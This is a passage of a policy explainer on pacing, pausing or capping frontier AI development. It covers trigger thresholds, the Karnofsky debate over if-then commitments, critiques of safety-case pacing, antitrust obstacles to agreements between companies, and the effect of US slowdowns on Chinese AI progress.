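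These judgements are probably easier than deciding whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, because auditors can look at what a company's chips are doing. Mistakes also matter less. If an auditor wrongly decides that a model is significantly more capable, the company only has to keep using its old model for two or three months. The trigger for a waiting period can therefore be much more sensitive than the trigger for a halt.

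### Was it a mistake to wait for evidence?

Karnofsky argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that research on AI risks could take decades to mature, while premature regulation might be badly designed and obstruct progress. He proposed that companies instead publish rough if-then commitments early and keep revising them as they notice problems, much as they do with their products.

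In an online exchange in 2026, Karnofsky defended this approach against a critic. He argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point when Anthropic's original policy implied it should stop. The earlier pause, he said, would have denied researchers many opportunities to study alignment on better models and done almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

The critic replied that he hadn't been asking for a pause in 2023, and that a short pause would have been useful mainly as a precedent. He complained that if-then commitments had taken talent and attention away from measures that would slow AI directly, such as legal liability for harm or a moratorium on new data centres. He thought people working on policy should have spent that time explaining the risk of extinction to lawmakers. He first claimed that most safety work at Anthropic was oriented around its policy,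 but later reduced his estimate to 15 to 20 percent.

Karnofsky answered that attempts to slow AI directly had made no progress, while companies had begun testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards. He says California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice partly follow this approach. His critic cites the EU's AI Act as support for the opposing view, because it imposes duties on every frontier developer whether or not a dangerous capability has appeared.

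Neither Karnofsky nor the critic can show what would have happened if the same people had lobbied for direct limits instead. They also disagree less about timing than it first seems. The critic said the ideal point to halt would have been roughly the level of capability he expected in early 2027, which is much closer to Karnofsky's view than to a pause in 2023. The harder question is whether a developer that promises to stop later will do so. The critic can point to Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause. Karnofsky can reply that a lack of political support weakened that commitment and would have been an even bigger obstacle to an immediate pause.

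### Can developers brake in time?

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) criticises the idea that a company should halt only when auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

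Developers could set the trigger earlier, which is what a safety buffer is for, but they would need to know how fast they were approaching the dangerous level. In the earlier example, a trigger set at 21 percent of that level had to drop to about 4 percent when the doubling time fell from four months to two. A trigger that early may already have fired. Westover comes close to saying this, since he considers the Hugging Face break-in and recent security failures sufficient evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe.

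He also doubts that anyone knows how to show that a very capable model is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors might accept weak arguments and approve dangerous work. A rule about deployment also doesn't stop thieves from taking a company's methods before the company deploys anything. Westover would start with a simpler restriction, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research.

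The best answer to him comes from his own organisation, the AI Futures Project, which in August described limits based on assessed risk as probably the ideal system, if the assessors were competent. Unlike a compute cap, such limits would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design. A constant cap also causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, and the group would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and better models could help with safety research. But it too thought that risk-based limits would take longer to prepare and would be easier for a government to abuse than a compute cap, which gives officials less room to favour one company over another.

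Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that any regulator with the power to stop AI development would be a single point of failure. He also expects large companies to shape the rules to keep out smaller ones, according to Freedom Bunker. A simple numerical limit reduces the first problem but not the second.

### What if rivals keep going?

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development if systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports the company's view that a pause by one developer would mostly give the lead to developers that kept going. Several leading developers would have to agree on when the pause started and ended and be able to check that the others had stopped, and no such arrangement existed.

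Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would also wait for a trigger. They want the US government to set thresholds for automated AI research and encourage companies that cross one to move resources away from the riskiest work. They aren't sure the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, but they think their plan will be impossible without preparation. Larsen and Dean's audited compute disclosures could be part of that preparation, because a conditional limit needs the same records as a permanent one.

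Agreements between companies may also be illegal. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that US antitrust law could treat them as deals between competitors to restrict output. Legislation could solve this, but Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 Senate votes and that Democrats will have 56 seats.

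A US law still wouldn't bind China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. A 60-to-90-day wait might delay US progress by 3.5 to 5 months, which is less than the current lead. A year's delay from a compute cap would erase that lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. ChinaTalk thinks they would slow down somewhat, because they would have less to copy.

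Amodei objects to a full pause because he worries about authoritarian states. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also warns that a country could halt progress only to resume it later from a worse position. Lifland would still pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead could provide. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the US could without losing.
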